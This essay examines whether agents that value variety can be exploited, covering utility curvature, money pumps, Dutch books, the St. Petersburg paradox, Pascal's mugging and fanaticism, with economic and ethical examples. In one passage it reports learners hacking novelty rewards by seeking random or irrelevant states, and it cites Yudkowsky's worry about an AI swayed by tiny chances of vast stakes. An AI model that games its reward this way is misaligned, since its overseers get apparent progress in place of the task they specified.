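# Can Agents That Value Variety Be Exploited?

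## What is an agent that values variety, and what counts as exploiting it?

An agent that values variety gains less and less from each additional unit of the same good, but still gains from every new kind of good. For example, a record collector might keep a second copy of a record as a spare, but would have little use for a third and would happily give away a tenth, while a record the collector has never owned is always welcome. Economists assume something like this about ordinary consumers. Some philosophers think the value of a world has the same structure, and engineers build a version of it into programs by rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. Anyone who knows that an agent values variety has some leverage over it. Whether they can use that leverage to cheat the agent, or to steer it somewhere it would not otherwise go, depends on exactly how the agent values variety and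 on what counts as cheating.

### Utility and diminishing returns

Decision theorists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, and the walker should take the umbrella.

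An agent's choices depend on the gaps between utilities as well as the ranking of outcomes. Suppose carrying the umbrella has utility 4, getting wet 2, and walking dry and unencumbered 8. The order is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for carrying it. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no choices, but a nonlinear rescaling can change them. This matters for a variety-valuing agent because the curvature of its utility function describes how it values variety.

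A good has diminishing marginal utility when each further unit adds less utility than the unit before. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that this is true of money. He gave the example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket but a pauper could not, although the odds and the prize are the same for both.

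Utility can have diminishing returns and still be unbounded. A utility function is bounded if there is some number it never exceeds, and unbounded otherwise. If x copies of a record gave utility √x, each copy would add less than the last, but 100 copies would give 10, a million would give 1,000, and utility would grow without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a survey of rivals to expected utility theory, lists infinite or unbounded value as one of four major challenges to the theory.

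A specific function makes the collector easier to reason about. Let the kinds of good be i = 1 to N, where a kind is a type of thing that the agent values separately from all others, and let x_i be the amount of kind i that the agent has. Then

U = Σ u(x_i), with u(x) = 1 − e^(−x).

One copy of a record gives the collector a value of 0.632, two copies 0.865, three copies 0.950 and ten copies 0.99995. Each copy adds about 37% of what the previous one added, and no number of copies gets past 1, the per-good ceiling. The total can still rise with each new kind of record, so one copy each of ten different records gives 6.32.

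The sum in the formula makes utility additive, so the value of one record does not depend on which others are on the shelf. This assumption is significant because it rules out a collector who wants the complete catalogue of one label and values the last missing record more than the first. The formula also treats all kinds as equally valuable, but only for convenience.

Economists call the shape of u constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, because what the agent already holds of a kind never changes its ranking of gambles over further amounts of that kind. For example, a collector prefers one copy of a new record for certain (an expected utility of 0.632) to an even chance of ten copies (0.5). A collector who already owns three copies gains only about a twentieth as much from either option, but both gains shrink by the same factor, so the choice is the same.

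Behrens and Murata (2005), in *General equilibrium models of monopolistic competition*, gave almost exactly this utility function to the consumers in a market model, but with a continuum of product varieties instead of a countable list. They proved that it displays "love for variety", meaning that utility rises with N when a fixed total quantity Q is spread evenly over N varieties. With the constants set as above, utility is N(1 − e^(−Q/N)). For a collector with room for ten records, ten copies of one title are worth just under 1, five copies each of two titles are worth 1.99, and two copies each of five titles are worth 4.32.

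### What exploitation means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone, in moral philosophy, as taking unfair advantage of them. It adds that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence. The chess sense is closer to the one needed here, since the issue is whether a taste for variety is a weakness that others can use. Even so, "exploitable" can mean at least three things, and an agent may be exploitable in one sense but not in another.

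One form of exploitation is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but that together leave it worse off for certain. The collector swaps one record for another, then for a third, then back to the original, paying a small fee each time, and ends up with the same records and less money. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with an example about academic jobs. A candidate in 1955 has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to the full professorship, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges $20 for each switch, so after three switches the candidate has the original offer back and is $60 poorer.

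A Dutch book does the same with bets. In a small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent who is 51% confident that a statement is true and also 51% confident that it is false will pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on each side. The two bets together cost $1.02 and return exactly $1.

Gustafsson counts an agent as exploited in this way only if it ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, and only if it knew in advance what choices it would face. The exploiter may not use information the agent lacks, because losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. In *Money-Pump Arguments* a final outcome includes everything the agent cares about, so a collector who enjoys swapping for its own sake, and pays for the enjoyment, has not lost anything.

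An agent can also be exploited with an unlikely promise of a huge reward. Suppose a stranger asks the collector for a record and promises a million unheard records in return. The collector thinks the chance of delivery is one in a hundred thousand, but hands the record over. If the million records would all be different kinds, the offer has an expected utility of 6.32, ten times the 0.632 that the collector gives up. Threats can work in the same way. Philosophers call it Pascal's mugging when the stakes are so large that an expected-utility maximizer gives in to an offer or threat that is almost surely empty.

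It is less obvious that the collector has made a mistake. The professor in the dean's office ends up worse off by the professor's own standards, whereas the collector has done what the collector's own probabilities and utilities recommend, even though this will lose 99,999 times out of 100,000. A critic has to fault either the probabilities or the utilities. Perhaps the collector should have trusted the promise less because it was so large, since a stranger with nothing to deliver can promise any amount. Or perhaps no prize should count for that much.

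The remaining kind of exploitation is selling the agent cheap imitations of variety. Suppose a dealer presses one recording under a hundred different labels, and a collector buys all hundred as new records. If the collector would have refused them knowing the recordings were identical, this is ordinary fraud, and better information would prevent it. The case is harder if the collector counts records with different labels as different records. That collector has no false belief and loses nothing according to its utility function. The purchases are bad only by the standard of what the collector, or its designer, was trying to value.

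The harder case, which does not require a swindler, is the usual one for machine learners. Engineers say that a program "hacks" its reward when the specified reward inadvertently leaves room for unintended shortcuts (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). Rewards for novelty are open to this. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), some methods that reward a learner for states unlike those in its memory tend, early on, to give high rewards to random or uninformative states. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a language model for unfamiliar lines of reasoning. To guard against hacking when the task was mathematics without outside tools, it excluded any Python code in the model's answers from the novelty reward, since the code was irrelevant to the problem however unfamiliar it looked.

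Giving up a lot for something one wants is not on this list. Suppose the collector owns ten copies of one record and none of another, and a dealer demands nine of the ten for a single copy of the new one. The trade leaves the collector with two records instead of ten, but better off. Utility rises from just under 1 to 1.26, because the nine surplus copies together added only 0.37. The collector would refuse to trade all ten copies for the new record, since that would leave utility at 0.632.

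One might still call the dealer greedy. John Locke thought it unjust to charge the captain of a distressed ship £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain but the terms are unfair. That complaint is about the seller. Nothing is wrong with the captain's preferences, since he would have lost the ship without the anchor. A high price becomes exploitation in one of the senses above only if the buyer could have kept the thing for free, the promise behind it is almost surely empty, or the thing that arrives is not what the buyer wanted.

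### Where such agents occur

The oldest formal work on agents of this kind is in economics. Matsuyama and Ushchev (2023), in *Love-for-Variety*, use the term for the utility consumers gain from a wider range of goods, or the productivity firms gain from a wider range of inputs. They note that it is central to theories of growth, international trade and economic geography. In the standard model it equals 1/(σ − 1), where σ > 1 measures how readily buyers substitute one good for another. At σ = 5 this is 0.25, so 1% more varieties, with the total quantity held fixed, raise utility by about 0.25%.

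In that model the figure stays at 0.25 however many varieties are already on sale. Matsuyama and Ushchev report that many find this implausible. The standard model also differs from the collector in having no ceiling on the utility from each good, which matters for exploitation. Utility from each variety is a power of the quantity, such as √x, so it keeps rising, though with diminishing returns. The function that Behrens and Murata studied does have a ceiling for each good.

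In ethics, a ranking of possible worlds takes the place of the agent. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill that grew out of joint work with Christian Tarsney, compares a world of vastly many excellent and very different lives with a world of equally many copies of the best of those lives. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, but most theories of population ethics imply the opposite. Raising every life in the varied world to the welfare of its best life would improve that world. It would then have the same welfare levels as the world of copies, so a theory that considers only welfare levels must rank the two equally. On such a theory, the world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world.

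In MacAskill's alternative, near-duplicate lives or experiences add less and less value, up to a limit. A toy version has nine types in a three-by-three grid. Each type can contribute at most 1, and welfare of one type also counts to some extent towards adjacent types because they are similar. Endless copies of a single type can approach a total of at most 6, while a varied population can approach 9. If welfare counted only towards its own type, this would be close to the collector's utility function with N = 9, and a single type could never contribute more than 1. In published responses to comments on the draft, MacAskill grants that valuing variety of experience is not a new idea.

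Machine learners come to value variety through a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching states they have seldom or never met. *CDE* (2025) describes a version for language models that groups similar answers into buckets and adds β/√n to each answer's reward, where n is the number of answers in its bucket so far and β sets the size of the bonus. The first answer in a bucket earns a bonus of β, the fourth β/2, and the hundredth β/10. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) proposed a bonus of the same form. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) instead penalizes an agent for returning to states it has already observed when doing so adds nothing to what it knows.

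These learners fit the definition only loosely. If β stays fixed, the bonuses from n visits to one bucket add up to roughly 2β√n, and the total after a hundred visits is about 18.6β. Visiting a hundred buckets once each would give 100β, so variety still earns far more than repetition. But the total from a single bucket has no upper limit, and returning to an old state always adds some bonus, whereas a tenth copy is worth nothing to the collector.

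## Do diminishing returns on each good limit total utility?

The collector can never get more than 1 unit of utility from any single record, however many copies arrive. This limits the collector's total utility only if the number of different records is also limited. If new ones keep appearing, the total can keep rising, and under some simple assumptions it rises in proportion to the collector's budget.

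### A society with only horses

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Economists there would probably find that utility rises with the number of horses, but only towards an upper limit. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with only horses, however many they had. If utility depended only on a person's total consumption, measured on one scale for both societies, the American would have to be consuming more than an infinite amount. Trammell avoids this by making utility depend on the range of products as well as the quantity.

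One could object that the man with a million horses was Genghis Khan, whose life had other advantages. Trammell replies that those advantages came from his rank. A fair comparison multiplies everybody's horses by the same number, so that the neighbours have a million too. Trammell still thinks the American is better off, and offers this as an intuition. The intuition seems hard to test, but anyone who denies it has to believe that enough horses would make up for the absence of modern medicine.

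### A ceiling that rises with the number of goods

The model has a continuous range of goods, from 0 to L, but it does little harm to think of L as the number of kinds. Utility from each good is isoelastic, which means that a 1% increase in the amount always lowers marginal utility by about the same percentage, γ. With γ above 1, an amount c of one good gives

u(c) = (1 − c^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1) when c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

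The zero ensures that the invention of a new good doesn't lower anyone's utility. Without it, the formula would give minus infinity for any good a person hadn't bought, so each new product would reduce the total utility of everyone who didn't buy it to minus infinity.

If every good costs 1 per unit, a consumer with a large enough budget C buys C/L of each, and total utility is

U = L × (1 − (C/L)^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1).

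The utility from each good has a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1). With the number of products L fixed, total utility U approaches L/(γ − 1) as the consumer's budget C grows. Adding products raises this total ceiling.

At γ = 2, each good gives a utility of 1 − 1/c, so total utility stays below L, the number of kinds of good. With ten kinds, a budget of 20 gives a total utility of 5, 40 gives 7.5, 100 gives 9 and 1,000 gives 9.9. With twenty kinds, a budget of 60 gives 13.3, more than any budget could give with ten.

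Now suppose that the supply of kinds never runs out. The talk does not work through this case, but it follows from the formula if all kinds cost the same and the buyer can choose how many to buy. Spreading C over n kinds gives

n(1 − n/C) = n − n²/C,

which is largest at n = C/2. The buyer should therefore take 2 units each of C/2 kinds. Each kind contributes 1/2, and the total is C/4. A budget of 20 yields 5, a budget of 200 yields 50, and a budget of 2 million yields 500,000.

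Utility is exactly linear in the budget, even though no good can contribute more than 1. A buyer who gets richer buys the same small amount of more kinds of goods, rather than more of the goods they already have, where returns are falling. Utility is also linear for other values of γ above 1, with different constants. The best amount of each kind is γ^(1/(γ−1)), and utility is the budget times γ^(−γ/(γ−1)). At γ = 3, the best amount is 1.73 and each unit of budget yields 0.19 units of utility.

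The advice to buy exactly 2 units of each good comes from the rule that amounts below 1 are worthless. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) uses a smoother function in which any amount is worth something. With the same curvature and a per-good ceiling of 1, the utility from c units of a good is c/(1 + c), so a budget C spread evenly over N kinds gives total utility C/(1 + C/N). Adding another kind always increases this total, which approaches C as N grows. Utility therefore becomes linear in the budget under both functions, although the slope is 1/4 under the first and 1 under Trammell's.

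### Why risk aversion fades

The collector's own utility function gives the same result. If α sets how fast returns diminish, and the agent spreads a budget W evenly over N kinds that cost 1 per unit and come in any fraction, total utility is

U = N(1 − e^(−αW/N)).

When N is large, αW/N is small. Since 1 − e^(−z) is close to z for small z, U approaches N × αW/N = αW, which is linear in W. At α = 1 and W = 10, utility rises from 6.32 with ten kinds to 9.52 with a hundred and 9.95 with a thousand. A collector who can buy only whole records does somewhat worse, gaining 0.632 from each new title, but their utility still grows linearly with the number of titles.

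An agent with linear utility is indifferent to risk. The usual measure of risk aversion is −U″/U′, the rate at which marginal utility falls relative to its level. Here U′ = αe^(−αW/N) and U″ = −(α²/N)e^(−αW/N), so risk aversion over the whole budget is α/N. An agent with 100 kinds of good is therefore 1/100 as risk-averse about its budget as an agent with one kind.

Suppose an agent with α = 1 has an even chance of receiving a budget of 10 or nothing. If it can buy only one kind of good, it would trade this gamble for a certain budget of as little as 0.69. With ten kinds it would require 3.80, and with a hundred, 4.88. The figure approaches the average payout, 5, as the number of kinds grows, even though the agent values each good in the same way throughout. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make an AI cautious by giving it diminishing returns on each good separately.

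The isoelastic agent changes in the same way. With γ = 2 and ten kinds, it prefers a certain budget of 20, worth 5, to a 50% chance of 200, worth 4.75. With unlimited kinds, it prefers the gamble, which is now worth 25, while the certain budget is still worth 5.

The way people save may reflect this. Investors accept much lower returns on bonds than on shares, as if their marginal utility fell steeply with wealth. Yet people also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, as if marginal utility fell only slowly. Trammell points out that a growing range of products would produce this pattern, because people who are richer next decade will also have more things to buy. In the model, the interest rate equals δ + γ(g_C − g_L), where δ is impatience and g_C and g_L are the growth rates of consumption and of the product range.

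As a made-up example, if the interest rate is 5%, impatience 1%, consumption growth 2% and product growth 1%, then γ is 4, but an economist who ignored new products would estimate 2. This is weak evidence, since habit formation and competition with one's neighbours could also explain the pattern, and Trammell does not say that new products are the most likely explanation.

A model in Trammell's later essay shows how an agent can be sated with almost every good and still want more. It uses the exponential function with α = 1, and good number n becomes free on date n. At date t, people take as much as they like of every good that is already free, which gives them a utility of t, and spend their money on goods that are not yet free. Those purchases add a constant 1/2, so total utility is t + 1/2, which grows without limit. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open the *Canterbury Tales*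 in as many browser windows as they like, so readers spend their money on new books.

### Bigger loaves and new characteristics

A new product does not always raise the limit on utility. Trammell's example is a loaf of bread twice the size of the old loaves but otherwise the same. Anyone who wants it could already have bought two old loaves, so it doesn't make a higher level of utility possible. A smartphone in the Golden Horde is different because no number of horses can do what it does.

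The economist William Nordhaus proposed pricing a product with a new characteristic by finding the income at which a consumer who could buy only the old goods would be as well off as a consumer with the actual income who can also buy the new one. This works for the large loaf. Trammell objects that when a product raises the ceiling on utility, there may be no such income. In the γ = 2 example, the consumer with twenty kinds and a budget of 60 had a utility of 13.3, but a consumer who could buy only ten of those kinds could not reach even 10 on any budget.

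The standard economic model of variety does not have this property. Dixit and Stiglitz, in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977), began from the observation that ordinary preferences already include a taste for variety. A consumer who is indifferent between one unit of good A and one unit of good B will usually prefer half a unit of each. They measured the value of a bundle by

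y = (Σ x_i^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1.

For n kinds in equal amounts x, this is y = x·n^(1/ρ). With ρ = 1/2, one unit each of ten kinds gives 100, while ten units of a single kind give only 10, so the consumer values variety. But 100 units of the single kind also give 100. Enough of one good can always replace the other nine, which is never true of records or horses in the models with a per-good ceiling.

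Economists measure this difference by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of two goods when the relative price changes by 1%. Dixit and Stiglitz's function has an elasticity of 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1, so the goods are substitutes. In Trammell's model the elasticity is 1/γ, which is below 1, so they are complements. If ρ were 1, the goods would be perfect substitutes and buyers would gain nothing from variety.

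Trammell grants that the real economy contains both sorts of good, and suggests that L should count only products different enough to be poor substitutes for each other. By that standard, forty kinds of toothpaste might add only one to L, though someone has to decide how different products must be to count separately.

An agent can also love variety and still have a ceiling on total utility. Suppose utility is 1 − 1/y, where y is Dixit and Stiglitz's measure and is at least 1. New kinds always raise y, but utility never passes 1. Growth models often have this structure, combining all goods into a single quantity and applying diminishing returns to it. The collector has no such ceiling because the collector's utility is additive, so each new record starts on the steep part of its own curve.

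### The St. Petersburg game

Philosophers and economists have argued about the same question for three centuries using a gambling problem. Someone flips a fair coin until it first comes up heads. If that takes n flips, the player wins 2^n dollars. The chance of winning $2 is 1/2, the chance of winning $4 is 1/4, and so on, so each possible prize adds $1 to the expected winnings. Since the number of possible prizes is infinite, so are the expected winnings. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to play, and three players in four win no more than $4.

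Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713. In 1728 Gabriel Cramér suggested that money beyond 10 or 20 million coins would give no additional pleasure, which makes the expected utility finite. Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of money grows only as its logarithm, which makes the game worth $4 even though utility has no upper limit.

Logarithmic utility makes the expected utility of this game finite, but Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes can make it infinite again. Suppose the prize after n flips is 10 raised to the power 2^n dollars. Its logarithm to base 10 is 2^n, so expected utility is infinite. The same method works for any utility function without an upper limit, because the casino can always find a prize worth 2^n units of utility. Menger concluded that only a limit on utility could solve the problem.

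An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a version of the game with prizes of chocolate ice cream. The player enjoys each tablespoon equally up to 32 and gets nothing from any more. The first five prizes each contribute 1 to expected utility, and all the rest together contribute 1, so the game is worth six tablespoons. But the entry denies that such limits on individual goods add up to a limit on total utility: "When you're sick of ice-cream, you still can enjoy Mozart."

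If the collector's prize after n flips is 2^n copies of one unheard record, the game has an expected utility of 0.93, and larger prizes could not raise it above 1. If the prize is the same number of discs but each is a different unheard record, every possible outcome adds 0.632 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite.

Dagobert Brito (1975) argued in *Becker's theory of the allocation of time and the St. Petersburg Paradox* that the utility anyone can get from a prize is limited because a life has only so many hours. He drew on Gary Becker's theory that a household combines the goods it buys with its own time to produce the things it enjoys. To enjoy a concert, for example, someone needs a free evening as well as a ticket.

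The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes Brito's argument differently, as saying that the coin flips might take too long. That objection would be easier to answer, because someone could determine the result in advance or replace the flips with a single dart thrown at a line, where the left half counts as heads on the first flip, the next quarter as heads on the second, and so on. A shortage of time to enjoy the prize is a more serious problem, and closer to Becker's theory.

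Suppose the collector has two hours a day for fifty years, or 36,500 hours, and each record takes an hour. The collector can hear at most 36,500 different records, so total utility cannot exceed 36,500 even if each record reaches its ceiling of 1. A million unheard records would be worth no more to the collector than the best 36,500 of them. (Whether a cap that high protects anyone is another matter.)

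In 1988 Tyler Cowen and Jack High replied to Brito with a game whose prizes include time as well as money. If the collector wins 2^n new records and 2^n hours in which to hear them, time is no longer scarce and expected utility is infinite again. The reply shows that the shortage of time limits what the world can supply to the collector, but not how much the collector would value having more, though one may doubt that anybody could provide such a prize.

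Aumann (1977), in *The St. Petersburg paradox*, had already argued that the prizes need not come from a fixed, finite list of commodities, or be commodities at all. They could be experiences the player has never had, such as entering a monastery or climbing a mountain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which could produce any required amount of pleasure.

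Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar, since nobody has an unlimited bank. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson answer that the offer still has infinite expected utility if the player thinks there is any chance the promise is true, because even a tiny chance multiplied by an infinite expected utility is infinite.

Limits on time and attention do matter for ordinary shoppers, and some economists think the standard model is wrong to leave them out. Conley and Driskill (2010), in *Dixit-Stiglitz approaches to international trade*, ask how many of the goods on Amazon the reader has consumed. Nobody would have time to buy them all, even with infinite money.

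In their example, each person can consume at most K kinds of product at once and gives each product a random weight between 0 and 1. A new product is useful only if it replaces something the person likes less. When every price is 1, each good's net contribution equals its weight. Someone with room for ten kinds can therefore gain at most 10, and their expected gain is 5 with ten products on sale, 9.46 with a hundred and 9.95 with a thousand.

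This describes a shopper well, and probably a record collector too. It applies less well to an ethical view that ranks whole worlds, because additional people can enjoy the additional kinds.

### When is there a total ceiling?

So far every kind of good has counted equally. If kind i instead has a weight w_i and can contribute at most that much utility, total utility cannot exceed the sum of the weights. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum is 2, so the agent's utility can never exceed 2, even though there are infinitely many kinds and each new one adds some utility.

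Shrinking weights do not always limit total utility, however. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum grows slowly but has no limit. The first ten kinds can contribute 2.93 in total, the first thousand 7.49, and the first million 14.4. If an agent with exponential utility and α = 1 divides a large budget W optimally among these kinds, it buys roughly W kinds and gets a utility of about ln W − 0.42, which is again Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm, apart from the constant. The agent's utility has no ceiling, but the agent stays cautious because each further unit of utility requires a budget about 2.7 times as large.

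In the table, utility is additive, returns are exponential with α = 1, every kind of good costs 1 per unit, and the agent can buy fractions of a unit.

| Kinds the agent can enjoy | Total ceiling | Best utility from a large budget W | Attitude to gambles over the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| N kinds with equal weights | N | N(1 − e^(−W/N)) | Risk-averse, but less so as N grows |
| Infinitely many, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 2 | Approaches 2 | Risk-averse |
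| Infinitely many, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | None | About ln W − 0.42 | Risk-averse, roughly as with Bernoulli's logarithm |
| Infinitely many with equal weights | None | Approaches W as the agent spreads the budget more thinly | Indifferent to risk in the limit |
| Infinitely many with equal weights, but time for only K of them | K | K(1 − e^(−W/K)) | The same as with K kinds |

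## Can a tiny chance of many new goods induce a bad choice?

An agent whose total utility has no upper limit will pay for a promise it hardly believes if the promised reward is large enough. Philosophers usually discuss this through the story of an unarmed mugger.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. The stranger's number has four arrows and is far larger.

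Almost everyone would disbelieve the stranger, but Yudkowsky argued that it is hard to justify a probability low enough to offset the stakes. The usual formal versions of Occam's razor give a hypothesis a lower probability if the shortest program that describes it is longer. A short program can describe an enormous number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that reasoned this way would let tiny chances of enormous stakes override everything else. He had no solution, though he would sooner have doubted his own grasp of rationality than paid the five dollars.

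In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of this at perhaps 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal lowers his estimate because he doubts that the man has so much money.

The mugger then says that he has magic powers and can offer Pascal extra happy days of life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values every additional happy day as much as the last, and the ten livres in his wallet are worth one such day to him. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16) chance that the mugger will keep his word, whatever he promises. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth to Pascal,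 so he hands it over.

The 17th-century wager that gave the problem its name concerned an infinite reward in heaven. The mugger offers Pascal only a finite number of days, so the oddities of infinity cannot explain the result.

### A mugger who promises new kinds

Pascal gives up his wallet because he values his trillionth happy day as much as his first. If happy days were a single kind of good whose total value to him was capped at 1, the mugger's promise would be worth at most 10^−16, and Pascal would keep his wallet. Similarly, if the collector thinks a promise of 10^100 copies of one record has a probability p of coming true, that promise is worth at most p.

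A better-informed mugger would promise N different records. One copy of each is worth 0.632pN in expectation, and several copies of each are worth nearly pN. If complying loses the agent c units of utility (utils), it should comply with an offer of several copies of each once N exceeds about c/p. At p = 10^−20 and a loss of 10 utils, the threshold is about 10^21 records, or 1.6 × 10^21 if the mugger offers only one copy of each.

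This calculation assumes that utility is additive, that every kind has equal weight, and that p stays the same however large N becomes. The last assumption is the easiest to dispute.

If only a million kinds are possible, the promise is worth at most 1,000,000p. An agent that must give up 10 utils to accept therefore ignores every such offer with odds below 1 in 100,000. A shorter list protects the agent better, so the collector who has time for only 36,500 records ignores offers with odds below 1 in 3,650. The collector would also refuse to give up a record, worth 0.632, for a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million new ones, because that chance is now worth at most 0.365.

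A finite list is not much use if it is long enough. There are 12^20, or about 3.8 × 10^21, melodies of twenty notes that use twelve pitches, even ignoring rhythm. An agent that counts each melody as a separate kind has a total ceiling, but it will still pay 10 utils for a 10^−20 chance of hearing them all. At this price and these odds, it behaves exactly like an agent with no ceiling. (Whether anyone should count all those melodies as different is a separate question.)

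Unequal weights help more. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, N kinds are worth about ln N, so the mugger has to promise roughly e^(10^21) kinds, a number with more than 400 billion billion digits. This agent is safe from anyone who has to deliver physical goods, but a mugger who only has to name a number can still exploit it, because 3↑↑↑3 is much larger.

### Is it a mistake to pay?

Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is harder to find a general rule that supports this choice without having strange consequences in other cases.

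*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and dies that night.

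Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for evaluating gambles must accept at least one of three unwelcome consequences:

- **Timidity.** Sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny decrease in its probability.
- **Fanaticism**, which they call recklessness. For any sure payoff and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is large enough that the gamble is better.
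- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof uses the devil's method. Without timidity, some increase in the payoff always makes up for a small enough cut in its probability. A finite number of these cuts can bring the probability from 1 down to any positive level. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the original certain payoff.

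Beckstead and Thomas define timidity and fanaticism for one type of payoff at a time, so the same collector can be timid about copies of one record and fanatical about different records. Suppose the devil offers copies of a single record, starting with one copy for certain. The first exchange raises expected utility from 0.632 to 0.999. The second would lower it to 0.998, because ten copies are already worth almost as much as a hundred, so the collector stops. If every disc is a different record, each exchange multiplies expected utility by 9.99, and the collector accepts all 50,000.

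With only a million possible kinds, the collector makes seven exchanges. The sixth provides one copy of every record and the seventh provides ten. The eighth would provide a hundred copies of each, so the collector refuses it and keeps a 99.3% chance of ten copies of everything. This is timid by definition, but it seems sensible because the devil has no new records left to offer. Timidity is harder to defend for goods that do not run out of value in this way. Beckstead and Thomas, for example, doubt that there is a limit to how much good additional happy lives can do.

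An agent that maximizes expected value is fanatical if and only if it places no upper limit on value. If a sure payoff is worth v and the gamble succeeds with probability p, the prize must be worth more than v/p for the gamble to be better. Such a prize exists for every v and p only if value has no upper limit.

Uncertainty about the right theory of value can make even a cautious agent fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, that each theory it takes seriously ranks options by expected utility, and that the agent prefers one option to another whenever it is better according to some of those theories and worse according to none. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the utilities in those theories. The sum has no upper limit if the utility in any one of the theories has none.

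Suppose an agent is 99.9% confident that only a million kinds matter, but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that every kind matters, and weights the two views by those probabilities. The mugger now needs to promise about 10^24 kinds instead of 10^21. Beckstead and Thomas think one could reasonably take this result as an objection to applying expected utility theory to uncertainty about values.

Fanaticism has costs too. A fanatical theory has to rank some gambles above every one of their own possible outcomes, or else deny that an option which turns out at least as well whatever happens is at least as good. The collector's St. Petersburg game, in which n coin flips win 2^n unheard records, is a gamble of this sort. Whatever it pays, the collector would give up the winnings to play again. (Whether someone could use this to drain the collector for certain is the subject of the next section.)

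Fanatics also tend to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain infinite payoffs are impossible, and must choose between building an excellent finite society and researching ways to achieve an infinite one. Fanatics would probably continue to devote nearly all their resources to the research, even as they became more certain it would fail. An endless supply of new kinds would be an infinite payoff for an additive agent without a total ceiling.

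### An argument from distant planets

Two principles that seem unrelated to muggers make it difficult to reject fanaticism, even though these drawbacks might be a reason to do so.

Separability is the principle that uncertainty about things a choice cannot affect should not change which option is better. Stochastic dominance is the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay, shows how the two principles together lead to fanaticism. The table gives a smaller version of the argument, with four equally likely states. The numbers are counts of happy lives, but they could also be counts of different records.

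| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe + distant planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky + distant planet | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The agent chooses between Safe and Risky and cannot influence the distant planet. With the planet included, both options have a one-in-four chance of each of the totals 1, 2 and 3. In the remaining quarter of cases, Safe gives a total of 4 and Risky gives 5, so Risky is better by stochastic dominance. By separability, the planet makes no difference to which option is better, so Risky is also better without it.

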